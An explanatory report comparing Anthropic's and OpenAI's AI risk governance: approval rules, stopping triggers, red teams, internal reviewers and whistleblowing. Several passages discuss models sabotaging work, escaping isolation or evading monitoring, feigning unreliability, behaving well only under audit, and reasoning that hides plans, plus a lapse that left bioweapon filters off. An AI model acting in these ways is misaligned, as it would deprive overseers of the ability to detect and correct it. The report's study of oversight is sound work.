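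Anthropic sets no maximum acceptable risk either. It must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals' systems. Anthropic could therefore honestly report that a model is dangerous and still conclude that it should proceed.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its earlier, broader commitment. Since then, its only firm promises to delay have depended on what competitors are doing. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing". After readers found the February text unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. This creates no duty, since any company is free to pause its own work.

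### Two signatures, and sometimes more

Specialists at Anthropic draft each risk report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any planned development or deployment should go ahead. They send the approved report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

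If marginal risk, the argument most open to abuse, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The policy requires no more than the two executives' consent for any other decision about a model.

The exception also gives a chief executive who wants to launch quickly a reason to believe that the safeguards are adequate. Suppose the executives could defend a launch by arguing either that safeguards make the risk small or that the risk is considerable but rivals' models already pose it. The two executives can approve the first argument by themselves, but they must also persuade the board and the Trust if they rely on the second. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role, so the two executives may decide for themselves whether the rule limiting their power applies. The board and the Trust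 would at least see the report and could object to that decision.

The approval rule also leaves a gap between periodic risk reports. It applies to those reports, but Anthropic doesn't state that the board and the Trust must approve the separate analysis it publishes when it launches a significantly more capable model between them. Anthropic also reviews some decisions to use models internally only after it has made them, in the next report, which must discuss how it made them and whether they still look reasonable.

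The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is a real check if the officer is willing to withhold it. The same officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and helps to propose amendments. The policy has no procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not give the board a specific power to reverse the two executives' decision, although a company's board can ordinarily overrule or replace its chief executive. The Trust gained some leverage in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the right to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers.

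### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI limits its Preparedness Framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework has High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented danger. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or, once connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process without human help.

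A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI research if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is double the rate of progress, so the same jump would take about ten weeks if Anthropic used the same starting pace.

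If automation cut the time to seven weeks, it would probably pass Anthropic's threshold but would not yet reach Critical on OpenAI's measure of speed. OpenAI's trigger therefore comes later, but it is supposed to halt development, whereas Anthropic's leads only to a conditional review or delay.

OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and must protect the model to a set security standard while developing it. If a model is High in cyber ability, large-scale internal deployment also requires safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to the framework, a model that could break out of its isolated environment or get past the monitoring might prevent OpenAI from tracking every other risk.

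Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The more sensible reading is that OpenAI must both define these safeguards and have them working before it resumes, because it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Read alone, the halt requirement would let the company resume once it had written down what the safeguards should be. When OpenAI published the framework, it had described safeguards only for High models.

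A rule to halt development when a model reaches a set risk level depends on testing during development. OpenAI requires tests before deployment, but it selects an earlier checkpoint for testing only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk by then. Its original framework promised tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Version 2 has no equivalent promise. A model could unexpectedly reach the Critical level in the middle of a training run, and the rule to halt would have no effect until someone tested the model.

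### Has the new Preparedness Framework appeared?

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra and two weeks before it classified the model as Critical. Constantin linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold and wrote that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

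No new Preparedness Framework appears among the posts dated 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. As long as the April 2025 text applies, the framework has a rule for stopping work on a Critical model but no detailed standard for the safeguards that would allow work to resume. OpenAI has since published security measures for Astra elsewhere. Measures for one model are easier to change than a standard for all models, and outsiders have more trouble telling which measures are conditions for continuing work and which are simply current practice.

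### Advice without a veto

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. Before testing, OpenAI sets score levels that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The group can depart from these levels when it makes its "holistic judgment", which can take account of weaknesses in the tests. It may also ask for more research, such as expert attacks on the safeguards or laboratory studies. If the model scores below these levels, the group may recommend no further action.

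When the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This gives the group a reason to avoid recommending a stop, although a narrow restriction is often better than a broad one.

The group's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses the chair and decides who serves again. It can also act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by refusing to finish its work. The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear.

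Even if every member of the group considered the safeguards on a High model inadequate, the chief executive could accept the remaining risk and order the release. OpenAI's rule against deploying High models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk would not prevent this, because the chief executive makes the final judgement about what is sufficient. The group's objection would remain on record, and employees could ask for a summary of it.

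OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports through its Safety and Security Committee, and where necessary the board "may reverse a decision" or require a different course. This power is broader than the one Anthropic's policy gives its board and Trust, because it doesn't depend on the argument the executives used. It is weaker in that OpenAI's board has to notice a decision and choose to act, whereas Anthropic must obtain approval when marginal risk is a major consideration. OpenAI doesn't require the board's prior consent even to release a Critical model. If the board intervened a week after a launch, it could withdraw the model but could not undo an attack already carried out with it.

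Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The executive the rule is meant to restrain can therefore approve a change to it, though the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but only to "potentially update" it.

### A lower bar for harm

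OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a wider range of events. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion and killed nobody would exceed this threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

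The newer framework sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the second and third tiers closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. The framework also covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's tests before launch could therefore block a model for its hacking skills but not for its skill at manipulating voters.

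OpenAI's rule is that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level, but says it considers the scale and probability of harm and includes a safety margin. If a model's risk is within the acceptable level, OpenAI "may" approve the model for continued development and internal use. This suggests that a model outside that level should not get such approval, but OpenAI never states that it must then halt development.

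OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken extra precautions when they could not confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5.

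OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which ones are necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary see material changes "for oversight", but OpenAI does not state that either must approve them. Anthropic's policy allows no delay in publishing the reasons for a material change, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days after making one, so outsiders could spend a month relying on a rule that no longer applied.

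### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these decisions concern finished models, but several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL training run continues. This would give training runs an argument-based trigger for pausing, since a run could not continue without a documented safety case.

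The proposed requirement is, at a minimum, for documentation, which might be little more than an organised account of the risks and safeguards. "Ideally" the documents would amount to safety cases. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI called them initial, expected them to change and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

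In September, then, the company was stating what it thought the rule should be. "Should be required" also doesn't specify who would impose the requirement, which affects how useful the rule would be. If the training team approves its own document, the rule only adds paperwork. The team has to persuade someone whose project is not at stake only when a separate group can reject the document.

By November, OpenAI had gone beyond stating aims and required a safety case for agents' research jobs. It had also introduced a narrower trigger. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet despite being cut off from it, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A chief executive could still change that system, but it can stop a job without anyone having to be persuaded first.

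Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits on superhuman AI would apply a similar principle across the industry. At the first limit, a developer's proof of adequate safeguards would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Without an answer, developers would have no designated body to submit their proof to.

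### How much turns on a verb

A company that says it "will" do something breaks its word if it doesn't, while one that says it "expects" to can say it was mistaken. "May" gives permission, and "aim to" or "strive to" commits the company to an effort that outsiders can hardly measure. Some of the weaker wording is reasonable, because no developer can honestly guarantee that attackers will never defeat its safeguards. It can still promise to stop selling a model if they do, though that promise is much rarer.

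A firmly worded promise can include an easier alternative. Anthropic says that it "will" either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or track and report noteworthy changes. It can therefore weaken a safeguard, disclose the change later, and still keep the promise, although it adds that it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

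Conditions have a similar effect. If OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with outsiders to test the model's dangerous abilities independently, but only "when available and feasible". A tight launch schedule might make such testing infeasible.

It is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise promise. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility. That may have been right about a three-day delay, but the company could identify the delay because the policy set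 a deadline. It would be very hard to show that Anthropic had failed to "strongly consider" a pause.

### How outsiders have rated the policies

When OpenAI released its current Preparedness Framework, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, gave it a mixed review in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He preferred its structure to the old version's and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he thought the proposed safeguards against misalignment were inadequate and worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber ability. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

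The framework's examples support him on that point. One possible check is to train a model to misbehave and confirm that the monitoring catches it with "a high recall rate", meaning a large share of the harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, a monitor with 90% recall would miss 100 and one with 99.9% recall would miss 1. Either rate might count as high, because OpenAI gives no figure. The examples are only illustrations, so OpenAI could set a demanding figure for a particular model, but the framework does not require it to.

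Organisations that grade AI developers have also given them low marks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, and rated no company better than "weak". In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company it assessed scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute's grades cover much more than written policies, so they are a poor guide to the strength of any one promise. Both assessments also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Assessors would probably give Anthropic's rewrite higher marks for disclosure and lower marks for commitment.

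## Who inside a developer is supposed to object?

Executives who decide whether to launch a model can consider only the objections they hear. Developers collect objections in four main ways. They have red teams attack a model or its safeguards, ask colleagues to criticise a risk report or safety case, appoint a safety officer or advisory committee, and let employees report breaches of the company's rules.

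| | Who picks the sceptics | What they see | When they speak | Must anyone answer? | Can they block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | The company | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Mostly before release | Only if release depends on the result | Only if release depends on the result |
| Internal reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, by a method its policy leaves open | The draft report and, for some reviewers, the evidence behind it | Before executives approve the report | No | No |
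| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Risk assessments, major contracts, breach reports | Before a decision | Yes, because the decision needs the officer's approval | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Before a decision | No, leadership can reject the advice | No |
| Anthropic staff who report a breach | Nobody, they come forward themselves | Whatever their work shows them | At any time | Yes, Anthropic must investigate | No |

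### Red teams and safety officers

A red team can demonstrate a problem, while other critics have to persuade people that something might go wrong. If the team gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent, their colleagues can no longer claim that the filters prevent this. A failed attack proves less, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

A red team's power after a successful attack depends on the developer's policy. In 2024, Anthropic required any generally available model under its stricter deployment standard to pass intensive red-teaming. Its current policy lists red-teaming among the protections the company will maintain, but doesn't specify any result that would stop a release.

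Red teams can also attack the company's own checks. Anthropic promises to use them to test its methods for auditing models at the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) recounts that a METR staff member has already tried to get around Anthropic's monitoring of internal use and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic already knew about more severe weaknesses than any of these, so their lower severity is only limited reassurance.

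Red-teamers often need access that would be dangerous to give an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's conclusion that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have found a red-teaming job with one of its outside vendors and used its models without the usual filters.

A safety officer has more formal power than a red team but also more of their own work to defend. Besides approving decisions about models, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches. These duties give the officer a wide view of the company, but they also mean that an objection to a launch can amount to a criticism of the officer's own work. An officer who gave the testing team too few staff has a reason to believe that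 the tests were good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group spreads the job over several people, but some of them may run projects that depend on the launch.

### How Anthropic collects criticism

Anthropic asks its staff to check each draft risk report for weak methods, gaps, and claims that need more evidence or a clearer explanation. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The staff's criticism goes with the report to the two executives who must approve it, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

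The directors therefore receive a criticism even if the drafters ignore it, but normally only after the executives have decided, and nobody has to answer it. Anthropic "may" use the feedback to improve the report. A director who finds an unanswered objection must work out alone whether it is serious, perhaps without the technical knowledge to do so. A written reply to each major objection would take little effort and would show the board where the drafters had no good answer.

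A much larger group reads the finished report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the unredacted version with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share that version with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company is growing and that some information important to the risk assessment is highly sensitive, and leaks do become more likely as more people see such information.

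The change matters because Anthropic relies on these readers to check its redactions. The company says employees with the full text will be able to object if they think the public version leaves out enough to require an outside review. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200. If managers choose the people closest to the project, the group will be well informed but may contain few sceptics.

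### The review of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic tried out this kind of review on Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a weakness in the company's code or corrupting the data used to train its successor. The report rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Holden Karnofsky, who had written the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, was one of the report's four authors.

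Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's alignment work. METR wrote an external review. The stress-testing team, like the company's other technical staff, could read the passages that Anthropic (2025) removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked the team whether those redactions were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author recalls that the team had the same information as the authors and checked their facts.

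The reviewers accepted the conclusion but disputed some of the argument, evidence and framing. They also suggested improvements for future reports. Bowman and his co-authors largely agreed with the reviews. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

The most concrete change was in how Anthropic trained its models' written reasoning. Part of the case for Opus 4 was that it could not carry out complicated sabotage without revealing its plans as it reasoned. But Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from putting harmful information in that reasoning, so finding no such plans there was less reassuring. The outside reviewers uncovered a misunderstanding about this among Anthropic's staff by asking questions. The company moved away from such training in two newer models, Claude Sonnet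 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Bowman and colleagues also substantially revised their account of how a model might cause harm. They credit these changes to the drafting and the two reviews together, so it is hard to tell how much the stress-testing team contributed on its own.

The exercise put little pressure on anyone. Opus 4 was already in use, and Anthropic had decided that it did not meet the threshold at which the policy then in force required such a report. The edits that followed the reviews mostly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. The report, published on 28 October 2025, covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Because the reviewers had no launch to delay, their colleagues could accept criticism more easily than if an objection had meant postponing a product.

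### Disagreement over the 2026 reports

Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. For its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave the stress-testing team the redacted passages, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review. The team had the same access to the report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. The company's policy requires it to show internal feedback to the board and the Trust, but does not require it to publish that feedback.

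The public learned of one internal dispute from a review written by an AI model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had given one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or excessively redacted what the company knew. Claude wrote in its review, which Anthropic also published, that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

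The disagreement was partly about what the ratings mean. Anthropic thought its evidence probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Thezvi thought the risk was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium", but noted that nobody seems to have defined these terms strictly. Without strict definitions, two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the rating, and a dissenter cannot show that the company chose the wrong one.

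Claude took 24 minutes over the review. It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic considered the criticisms fair but published the report anyway, saying that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

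An AI reviewer can read more internal records in half an hour than a person could in weeks, and it owns no shares in the developer. But Claude was assessing whether Claude models were dangerous, a conflict of interest that it disclosed at the start. If the models were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, the reviewer might be misaligned in the same way. Its criticisms deserve more weight than its general approval because people can check the criticisms against the records.

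The August report also revealed a failure that the February report had missed. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other failures of this kind were more likely than it had thought. It revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

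The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer could have checked every argument in it, found them all sound, and still missed the problem. To catch such an omission, a reviewer has to know how the company works or ask a question that its writers did not think of.

Reviewers also have much less time before Anthropic puts a new model into wide internal use. For its latest internal model, the review at this stage consisted mainly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Thezvi welcomed the review but suggested that the main one should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use may pose the greatest danger. Anthropic did begin with a limited deployment of its latest internal model in areas where it had better controls.

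### How to attack a safety case

Reviewers can examine a safety case more thoroughly by taking it apart claim by claim. For each claim, they list possible *defeaters*, the safety engineering term for anything that would make the claim false or undermine the evidence for it. A second team then has the job of finding one. The pilot report on Opus 4 suits this method because much of its argument depends on three general claims. The last two columns below are illustrations, not a record of what Anthropic's reviewers did.

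| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Some of its evidence | What would defeat the claim | What a second team could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work | It often makes clear errors on long tasks, even in programming | It does much better with other tools, or is underperforming on purpose | Build better tools and train the model on the tasks |
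| It cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks | It did badly in three tests of covert sabotage | Better prompts make it stealthier, or its written reasoning omits its real plans | Spend longer on prompts and test whether the reasoning matches the actions |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An alignment audit and monitoring found no such goals | It recognises audits and behaves well in them | Train another model to have a hidden goal and see whether the auditors find it |

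Anthropic had answers to some of these challenges. It thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be faking its unreliability, because the company had trained it hard to perform well and because unreliable models get less access. It was less confident about the tests of covert sabotage. In one, the model had to complete a harmless task and a harmful one without anyone noticing the second. When Opus 4 used extended reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task. But Anthropic conceded that better prompts might noticeably improve its performance, so a second team could start by trying them.

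Some claims deserve more attention because others depend on them. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A second team with only a week should spend most of it on that claim, because several supporting arguments add little protection if one discovery would defeat them all.

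Thezvi raised a related objection to the report's list of eight routes to disaster. Anthropic had an answer for each, but it had planned for those eight, so its answers are weak evidence that it was ready for a route it had not considered. A second team could test this by inventing four new routes and keeping them secret until the safeguards were in place. If the safeguards stopped only one of the four, Anthropic would learn more than it could from another argument about the original eight.

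Some researchers suggest having the attackers write a separate document, a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous and which reviewers read alongside the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are sceptical of this idea. They specialise in safety assurance, which means showing that hazardous systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants are safe enough. They point out that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason to doubt the value of the separate document, but a team can look for defeaters without writing one.

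Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers start safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. According to Feakins and colleagues, developers then treat the model as safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they expect an engine to be safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design. OpenAI's requirement for an approved safety case before a research job begins would meet part of this objection.

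Reviewers also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and gives evidence for this, but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough. If a model failed 50 hacking exercises, for instance, this would support the claim only if the exercises resembled the attacks that people feared. Reviewers can challenge an assumption more easily when it is written down.

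Without such an argument and a continuing effort to find hazards, a safety case can turn into what assurance specialists call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly thinks that safety cases have a bad effect on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

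The comparison with engineering is limited because nobody can yet explain how the parts of a large AI model prevent a failure, as engineers can for an engine. Partly for this reason, Anthropic called its 2025 document a risk report. The document described the risk as Anthropic saw it and did not claim to meet a fixed standard. Its lead author has acknowledged that AI lacks the rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics that the term "safety case" implies in other fields.

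### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report this anonymously or by name. The complaint can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to another recipient, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, although a director would seem the natural recipient.

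This channel imposes more duties on the company than the request for feedback does. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record what it finds, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, and must hear promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" tell the public about such a breach but doesn't have to.

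Vague promises weaken the channel for reporting breaches as well as the policy itself. Since Anthropic sets no maximum acceptable risk, an employee might believe that a model is dangerous but be unable to name a rule the company has broken. The channel would work well for reporting a missed deadline or a filter that someone had switched off. But a researcher who thought the company was underestimating a danger would have to rely on the feedback process, where nobody is required to respond.

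Anthropic also promises the channel only to its staff. The people who used its models without filters for eleven months mostly worked for outside vendors, and some of them were well placed to notice the models answering questions they should have refused.

Employees whose concerns are not resolved inside the company may want to speak publicly, but some employment and severance contracts include a *non-disparagement clause*, which forbids them to criticise the company. Anthropic promises not to impose such a clause in a way that could discourage current or former staff, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns publicly. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the person free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because outsiders might otherwise mistake a former employee's silence for approval. These terms do not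 give anyone permission to publish confidential documents, so a critic who calls a model unsafe may be unable to show why.

### Can colleagues be independent?

Anthropic's internal reviewers fall far short of the independence it requires of external ones. An external reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. An employee's salary alone is enough to fail this test, and many technology workers also own shares in their employer.

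Internal reviewers also work to the same timetable as the people they review. Citing a lack of time, Anthropic published its 2025 pilot with some disagreements unresolved and its August 2026 report without fully addressing criticisms that it considered fair. Both reports covered models already in use, and time pressure is likely to be greater before an important launch.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI developers divide responsibility for risk among three groups, as banks and many other large companies already do. The teams that build and release models manage the risks they create. Specialists in risk and compliance advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether the whole system works, and report to the board instead of the executives.

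In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could discover when a company's safety practices are not working and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. At Anthropic, the stress-testing team and the Responsible Scaling Officer already do much of the advising and challenging. Unlike them, an internal audit department would be overseen by the board, not the chief executive, and ideally the board would also control its budget and the appointment of its head. The auditors would still be employees, perhaps with shares, but the executives whose decisions they criticised would have less power over their careers.

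Anthropic has adopted some elements of an audit. It promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly and to commission an outside check, about once a year, on whether it followed its main procedures. That check covers only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had collected feedback on a risk report without considering whether the feedback was right.

A common objection is that auditors and other outsiders lack the knowledge to criticise this work well. They may not know which experiments the researchers abandoned, which results surprised them, or how much a better prompt would change a test score. Few people have this expertise, and developers already employ many of them. An auditor who has never trained a model may end up counting signatures, which is easy but would not have revealed that the filters were off.

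But outsiders have raised substantial objections when they had access to internal material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which drew on unpublished Anthropic documents, found that part of the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. During the 2025 pilot, the confusion about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4 also came to light only when outsiders asked questions, although the company's own reviewers had access to the same information as the authors. People who work together can share an assumption for months without noticing it, while a newcomer may ask about it because nobody has explained it. Outside reviewers still depend on the company to provide the right documents and answer honestly.

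## Do appointed sceptics and stopping rules work in other fields?

Outsiders' questions uncovered a misunderstanding at Anthropic, but one case is not enough to tell whether sceptics generally improve decisions. Psychologists have studied this question for more than fifty years, often by giving similar groups the same problem and assigning a critic to only some of them. Medicine and engineering have long used stopping rules, and some failures of those rules are well documented.

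### Role-played and real disagreement

The best-known form of appointed dissent, the *devil's advocate*, is named after a post in the Catholic Church. From 1587, the holder of the post argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. In modern experiments, researchers ask one member of a group to criticise the plan the others favour, or give participants a written critique. In a related technique, *dialectical inquiry*, the critic must also argue for an alternative plan.

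In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation and no criticism of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), his main finding was that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. The advantage was less consistent for dialectical inquiry.

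Many participants in this research read an expert's advice, with or without a critique, and then made forecasts that the researchers could score. They never argued with anyone. This is more like a director reading staff criticism of a risk report than a tense meeting the night before a launch.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), a later review, covered 52 studies over fifty years. The experiments still favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups consisted mostly of students, whereas the case studies were mostly of working managers. Fjermestad also noted that leadership plays a clear part in the case studies but is missing from the experiments. This is a serious gap in the experiments when applying their results to a company, where a chief executive may be free to ignore an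 objection.

Appointed critics can also cause bad feeling. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave team members different clues, so that a team could find the best option only by sharing them. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they had more personal conflict.

These experiments mostly compare an appointed critic with no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to compare an appointed critic with a person who really disagrees. She describes her first experiment, begun in 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose the compensation for pain and suffering from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone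 began below $150,000.

The messages each participant saw from the others were scripted. In some groups everybody agreed, while in others one person argued for high compensation. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the dissenter's own opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants who believed the dissent was sincere listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who believed they had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held.

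In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it would help if the group knew what the advocate really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter, who worked for the experimenters, again typed from a script. In three versions of the experiment, the dissenter was assigned to play devil's advocate. The group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument in the first version, knew that the advocate disagreed with it in the second, and did not know what the advocate believed in the third. In a fourth version, the dissenter made the same argument without having been asked to.

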